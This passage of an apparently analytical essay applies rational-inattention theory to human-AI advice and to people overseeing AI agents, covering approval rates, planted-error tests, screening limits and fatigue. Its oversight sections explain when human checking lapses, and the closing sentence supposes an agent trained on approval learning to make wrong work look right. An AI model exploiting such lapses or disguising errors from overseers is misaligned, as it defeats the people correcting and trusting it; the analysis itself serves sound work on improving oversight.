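Advice can also divert attention without reducing the number of cases a person looks at. Chen and colleagues describe a triage task with three high-stakes categories, each worth 30 when correctly identified, and a routine category worth 5. Although 62% of cases are routine, someone who finds information very hard to process never chooses that label and tries only to tell the three high-stakes categories apart. In four cases out of five, advice raises the probability that the case is routine to 70%, which makes the routine label worth using. The person then attends less to the differences among the high-stakes categories,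 and decision quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567.

That is a drop of only 0.6%, in a task where paying attention takes so much effort that the person identifies 40% of high-stakes cases, compared with 33% by guessing. The example proves that such harm is possible but gives no reason to expect it to be large. Chen and colleagues also show that the harm cannot occur in labelling tasks like this one if all the labels carry equal stakes, or if there are only three labels. That result doesn't cover the treatment example, because the doctor is choosing between two actions and doesn't have to name the patient's condition.

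### More informative and clearer advice

Partly improving the advice can make decisions worse. In the treatment example, decision quality is 0.364 with no advice, 0.300 when the system identifies severe patients, and 0.600 when it identifies all three kinds. Quality falls at first because the doctor stops checking once the advice is moderately informative, even though that advice can't replace the check. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some piece of advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in such a way that quality first declines and then recovers.

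Making advice easier to read can have the same effect. If interpreting the system's output takes more effort per nat than examining the patient, the doctor ignores the output, and quality stays at 0.364. If a better display removes that effort, the doctor reads the output and stops examining the patient, and quality drops to 0.300.

Explanations do more good in the model in *Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt. The question again has two possible answers, but the person doesn't know whether the machine is reliable. A good machine always predicts correctly, and a bad one flips a coin. An explanation is a clue to which kind of machine it is. Overreliance is the share of cases in which the person wrongly agrees with the machine, and underreliance is the share in which they wrongly disagree.

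Weak explanations change nothing, because the person still checks every case and accuracy stays at the level set by λ, as it did in the hiring problem. Once explanations are good enough that the person can decide some cases without checking further, accuracy rises and overreliance falls, but underreliance rises. This happens because the person relies less on a prediction when its explanation looks poor, and so sometimes rejects a correct one.

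For example, let λ be 1, the prior 50%, and the chance of a good machine 40%. Without useful explanations, the person is right 73% of the time, wrongly agrees with the machine 25% of the time and wrongly disagrees 2% of the time. If explanations always reveal whether the machine is good, accuracy rises to 84%, and each kind of error occurs 8% of the time. An evaluator who counted only wrong disagreements would conclude that explanations made people worse at using the machine. Boyacı and colleagues find that all three effects grow with λ, which is higher for people who are short of time, so explanations matter most to them.

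### How people respond to advice

In the most detailed experiment on this question, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, which the experimenters had derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o and adjusted to match actual frequencies. Participants could then search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate stated probabilities gave them a better chance of winning a larger prize.

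Participants checked less when the advice was more decisive, as rational inattention predicts. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the displayed probability was 100% than when it was 50%. But even at 100%, when there was nothing left to find out, they spent more time than they needed to read the statement and enter an answer.

Reduced effort did not cancel the benefit of the advice. Participants were right 73.5% of the time with the full AI assessment, compared with a predicted 67.3% without it, and a second experiment confirmed a significant gain. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with the displayed probability. Under Chen and colleagues' criterion, advice can never do harm if the curve linking beliefs to decision quality is convex. The estimated curve was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). Because the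 task had only two states, this result supports the part of the theory in which advice does no harm but does not test the three-state examples.

Accuracy was fairly flat where the AI assessment was uncertain, as the formula for $A(\mu)$ implies, but other parts of the curve are hard to reconcile with rational inattention. When the displayed probability was below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than if they had followed the AI. At 81%, for example, they were right about 79% of the time, while following the AI would have made them right 81% of the time. A rationally inattentive person could not do worse than the advice, because following it is always an option and takes no attention. On average, participants were hardly more accurate than the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI, because these losses offset most of what they gained when it was unsure.

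In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported a larger effect on effort in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with 181 recruiters. According to Agarwal and colleagues, recruiters' effort was so sensitive to the AI signal that they were more accurate overall when the signal was less precise. Shannon's cost cannot explain this result if the recruiters faced a yes-or-no question, because a convex curve rules it out. A fixed cost of opening a résumé, a judgement with more than two possible states, or misplaced trust in the AI system could explain it. The experiment shows that better advice can lead to worse decisions, but it predates current systems and provides little evidence of how often that happens with them.

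*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, by Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin, examines professional tennis umpires' calls after tournaments began to let the Hawk-Eye camera system overturn them. The umpires received no advice before making a call, but they knew the system might correct them afterwards. In the November 2026 version of the study, their initial accuracy did not fall, even though they could have left hard calls to Hawk-Eye. They wrongly called fewer balls out and more balls in. A wrong "out" call halts a rally that should have continued, which makes it particularly awkward to have corrected in public. An umpire with limited attention who dislikes such corrections would shift errors in this direction. This is evidence that people adjust to the consequences of different mistakes, but it doesn't show how they treat advice that arrives before they decide.

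### Misjudged advice

People may also use advice badly because they misjudge its value, however much effort they make. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. The experimenters concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

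Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the second mistake, which they call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose the odds of disease are 1 to 1 before anyone sees a scan, and a radiologist and an AI system each raise them to 3 to 1 because of the same shadow. The correct probability is 75%, but a radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and arrives at 90%. Because underweighting makes people respond too little to advice and double counting makes them respond too much, the two mistakes can partly hide each other in data on final decisions.

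Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how advice changes the information people gather, as well as what they decide. That would show whether a doctor stopped opening records after the AI system arrived. It wouldn't fully separate the explanations, because someone who overestimates their own knowledge will also stop looking too early, so experimenters would need to measure people's beliefs too. In the treatment example, a rationally inattentive doctor who withholds treatment without an examination still correctly puts the chance that the patient is low-risk at one in three, while a doctor who misjudges the advice would state a different figure.

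Changing the stakes would provide another test. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so the rationally inattentive doctor would start examining the remaining patients again. But people would not learn from higher stakes alone how much an AI assessment overlaps with their own evidence. An experimenter could also show people all the available evidence in a form that needs no further effort. Any remaining loss would have to come from misjudgement.

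Agarwal and colleagues made some progress on this in the fact-checking study by comparing participants' stated beliefs with and without AI assistance. They attributed at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers to errors in combining information. Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI assessment but far too much to what they had found themselves, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. This differs from the radiology experiment, where the problem was traced to too little confidence in the AI. Advice reduced effort in the fact-checking study, but its estimated effect on the quality of what participants learned was small.

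As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues proposed letting the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leaving the rest to people. Also showing those people the AI's assessment raised predicted accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best design still sent some statements to people, but it was negligibly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI.

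## People supervising AI agents

When an AI agent does the work itself, the person becomes an overseer, who approves or rejects what the agent has done. Suppose that approving a correct output is worth 1 to the overseer, rejecting a wrong one is worth 5, and either mistake is worth 0. Information costs λ = 2 per nat. The overseer knows how often the agent is wrong but has to read an output to learn anything about that particular one. Matějka and McKay's choice rule then gives these results:

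| Agent's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors approved per 1,000 outputs | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 32% | 19 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 72% | 11% | 28 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 35% | 2.6% | 33 | 3.4% |
| 3.4% | 0% | 0% | 34 | 3.4% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 20 | 2.0% |

The overseer stops reading once the error rate falls below

$$\frac{1-e^{-1/2}}{e^{5/2}-e^{-1/2}}\approx 3.4\%,$$

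where 1/2 and 5/2 are the two payoffs divided by λ. As in the hiring example, the error rate changes how often the overseer becomes sure enough to approve, but not how sure that is, so the last column stays at 3.4% until reading stops.

Reducing an agent's error rate from 10% to 3.4% therefore doesn't make approved work safer. The number of errors that get through rises from 28 to 34 per 1,000 outputs because the overseer approves more. The overseer benefits by no longer rejecting correct outputs, down from about 102 per 1,000, and no longer having to process information, down from 0.085 nats per output. Below 3.4%, further improvement does make approved work safer, but the overseer contributes nothing to that gain.

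### Keeping an overseer reading

An employer might try to change this by raising the stakes, making outputs easier to check, or mixing in deliberate errors as a test. For an agent with a 5% error rate, the same rule gives:

| Change | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate below which reading stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Rejecting a wrong output is worth 10 | 95% | 7.7% | 0.27% |
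| λ falls from 2 to 1 | 92% | 2.8% | 0.43% |
| One planted error for every 18 real outputs | 72% | 11% | Reading never stops |

Overseers catch the most errors when the stakes are raised, but they also become more suspicious of correct work. Raising the stakes helps only if the overseer personally feels the increase. When a new display makes the output easier to check, overseers catch nearly as many errors, with few extra false alarms. The display must make it easier to find out whether the output is right, not just make the output look clearer.

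Planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs that overseers see to 10%, so they read as carefully as if the agent itself were wrong that often. Even if the agent became perfect, about 5% of outputs would still be wrong. This assumes that overseers know errors are being planted, can't tell planted errors from real ones, and lose as much by missing either kind. If they lose nothing by missing a planted error, planting can't get overseers who have stopped reading to start again, because a wrong output is then less likely to matter to them.

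Some evidence supports the first two remedies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, since clicking "approve" takes far less effort than reconstructing what the code should do. It cites research on overreliance in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. The display does seem to matter for agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in user studies of an agent that operates a computer, people missed small but important errors when they had to look for them in a long record of the agent's steps.

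### Approval rates

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published figures on approval. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading, because an overseer who read everything perfectly would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad. But many users have stopped deciding case by case. By June 2026, 62% had either turned permission checks off at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The theory predicts this when an option is no longer worth considering. The much higher rejection rate for plans also fits the theory, since a plan is short and affects many later steps. However,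 people may just disagree with plans more often, and the two rates can't distinguish this from closer reading.

Anthropic also had a research vendor run something close to a planted-error test. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

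Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning to expect fewer bad commands. Suppose an overseer initially expects one bad command in 20, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier requests. After 50 safe commands, the estimate falls to one in 70, or 1.4%. With the payoffs used above, the overseer would go from catching 35% of errors to catching none, even without getting tired. A break could help separate the two explanations, because it should restore the attention of a tired overseer but not of one who has learned to expect safe commands.

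Longer-term use shows a similar drift. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. Even experienced users left over 90% of its steps uninterrupted. Some of this trust was probably justified, since the product was improving over the same period.

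### How developers check an agent's work

Approval rates don't show what people look at before they approve. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers began overseeing the agent well before there was anything to approve, by setting limits on it, planning the task with it and breaking the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and did most of their checking afterwards.

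To get through that checking, many relied on shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library it was using.

How much developers checked depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Participants interviewed in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI system.

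All this fits the general idea that people weigh the benefits of checking against the effort. It fits the entropy cost less well, because the developers couldn't get information in whatever form they liked. They had a plan, tests and code, and checking each took a different amount of effort and could miss different problems. Reading the plan more carefully won't reveal that the agent departed from it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) raises a similar problem with summaries, which can leave out a decisive step the agent took.

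Dhanorkar and colleagues interpret the shortcuts as "good enough" oversight, an idea from bounded rationality, where people settle for an acceptable option without looking for the best one. Under rational inattention, the shortcuts would be the best available use of limited attention, which is a stronger claim. The interviews aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right, because nobody measured how many errors the developers missed with each shortcut. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip watching. Agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it isn't clear that the same habits would work for those jobs.

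Several developers found an agent's code harder to check because they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while trying to understand the code just to change something like a font size. Delegation can therefore raise λ, which the approval example leaves out because its λ doesn't depend on who did the work. Asking the agent for a correction can also raise λ, since the agent may change other parts of the code and the developer then has to read everything again.

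### One budget for many outputs

So far we have assumed that λ stays the same however many outputs arrive. But an overseer with a fixed working day is closer to Sims's original model, in which attention to one thing leaves less for the rest. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention.

Suppose the overseer of the agent with a 5% error rate receives 2,000 outputs a day instead of 1,000. Spreading the same total attention over all of them has the same effect as raising λ from 2 to about 2.24. The overseer then catches 19% of errors instead of 35%, and approves 81 errors a day instead of 33.

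Knowing which tasks are hard helps an overseer catch errors. Suppose an agent is wrong 3% of the time overall, but 1% of the time on routine tasks and 21% on the hardest tenth of tasks. With λ at 2 again, an overseer who can't tell the tasks apart reads nothing. If a label identifies the hard tasks, the overseer reads those outputs and catches 91% of the errors on them, or 64% of all the agent's errors. However, the overseer also rejects about a third of the correct outputs on hard tasks.

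You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a general limit on how much such sorting can achieve. A cheap screen looks at $K$ items and an expensive check follows up on $B$ of them. Only a fraction $p$ of the items would reveal anything if checked, and the screen gives a noisy hint about which ones. The total information gained is roughly

$$I_{\text{ver}}\,B\left(p + c\sqrt{\frac{JK}{B}}\right),$$

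where $I_{\text{ver}}$ is the information from checking one useful item, $J$ is the mutual information in bits between the screen's hint and whether the item is useful, and $c$ is at most about 0.59. The bracket is the share of checks that turn out to be useful, so it can't exceed 1.

If a person can check 100 of 1,000 items and 5% of the items are useful, checking at random finds about 5 useful items. A very weak screen, with $J$ = 0.01 bits, could raise that to at most 24. Screening 4,000 items with the same 100 checks could raise it to at most 42. The maximum gain over random checking grows with the square root of the number of items screened, so screening four times as many doubles it. Even a poor screen can therefore help people find more useful items with a limited number of checks, when screening takes few resources.

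An important exception is when the checks cover only a tiny share of the items. The screen then has to give a few items scores far above the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of items screened. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the top 0.01% begins at 3.7, so screening a hundred times as many items per check finds items that look only somewhat more suspicious.

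You's result also counts every bit of information equally, but an overseer would want to weigh a step that deletes a database more heavily than one that renames a file. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating attention before actions that are hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect people other than the user. So a screen for agents would need to predict harm as well as uncertainty.

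Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, asks what happens when AI makes work cheaper to produce but leaves the attention available for checking it unchanged. The setting is academic research. Readers can ignore a paper, verify it at a cost $c_v$, or trust it unread. A correct result is worth $V$, a wrong one does damage $D$, and the author's reputation ρ is the probability that the paper is correct. Readers verify when

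$$\frac{c_v}{V} \le \rho < 1-\frac{c_v}{D},$$

ignore authors below this range and trust those above it. With $V$ = 1 and $D$ = 2, a verification cost of 0.2 means that readers check authors with reputations from 20% to 90%. If the cost rises to 0.5, they check only those from 50% to 75%. At two-thirds the range disappears.

The cost rises because authors write more papers when writing gets cheaper, and readers must divide the same attention among all of them. As the cost of writing approaches zero, readers still verify as many papers as before, but the verified share of all papers also approaches zero. In the limit, readers choose which papers to use by reputation alone. The range widens again only if the attention needed to check a paper falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing one.

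The upper cutoff matches the point at which an overseer stops reading an accurate agent's work. The lower cutoff matches the point at which an overseer with too much to read may discard a less reliable agent's work unread, including the parts that are right. The comparison is imperfect because authors in Kuhle's model decide how much to write, whereas the overseer or the employer usually decides how much work to give an agent. An organisation can therefore have its agents produce less, an option that academic readers lack.

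Another option is to have AI systems do the checking. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. But Kuhle's model shows that agreement can mislead when many answers come from the same AI system. Suppose that careful papers are right 80% of the time, independently of each other, while papers written with the same AI system all repeat its answer. Once the papers written with AI make up more than 37.5% of a large literature, the majority view is right only when the AI system is. Kuhle also cites a 2025 study of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard in that study, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Agreement between two agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

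### Overseers who don't fit the model

Real overseers rarely know an agent's error rate. Someone who believes it is 2% when it is actually 10% will approve everything, and 10% of approved work will be wrong. This belief can persist because approving work without reading it gives no evidence about whether it was right. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, while another paid less attention as permission requests became familiar. Neither horror stories nor familiarity is a reliable guide to an error rate. The theory can accommodate this failure because the overseer is still choosing sensibly given a mistaken prior. An organisation can correct the prior by checking a random sample thoroughly and telling overseers the results for each type of task.

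Fatigue and loss of skill are harder to deal with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. Repeated approvals tire people, watching from outside makes them lose track of what the system is doing, and they get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators least prepared to step in when they are most needed. It is a position paper that reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own reports.

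In the approval example, fatigue would appear as a rise in λ, and even a small rise can greatly reduce the share of errors the overseer catches. If λ rises from 2 to 2.5, that share falls from 72% to 59% when the agent has a 10% error rate, and from 35% to 2% when it has a 5% error rate. An overseer of a fairly reliable agent is already close to giving up reading, so a little tiredness can make them stop almost entirely. Breaks and rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would help by keeping λ down. They also suggest planting known errors and treating a missed one as a signal that someone needs a break or retraining, though they warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

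The theory can account for skill loss if the model covers more than one decision, because skipping a check today makes checking harder next year. An overseer who foresaw this would read more than someone following the simple rule, or would regularly do some of the work without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues also propose. The theory has more trouble explaining lapses that nobody chooses. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they hadn't noticed at the time that they had stopped paying proper attention, and changing incentives may have little effect on someone who believes they are still checking.

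The overseer may also bear only part of the harm from a missed error. Suppose that catching an error is worth 10 to society but only 5 to the overseer. At a 5% error rate, the overseer catches 35% of errors, whereas someone who valued each catch at 10 would catch 95%, as the table of remedies shows. The overseer is choosing correctly given their own payoffs, so training or better information about the error rate won't close the gap, but changing the payoffs can. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approval, and that employers reward careful checking and drop output targets that discourage it.

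Laws that require human oversight don't automatically change those payoffs. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that many agents may fall outside that class, and argues that the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even once those duties apply, a company could appoint an overseer who has little time and nothing to lose by approving, and the choice rule predicts that this person would read very little.

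The calculations also assume that an agent's errors are accidental. If training on people's approval has taught the agent to make wrong work look right, overseers will catch fewer errors than the calculations predict.
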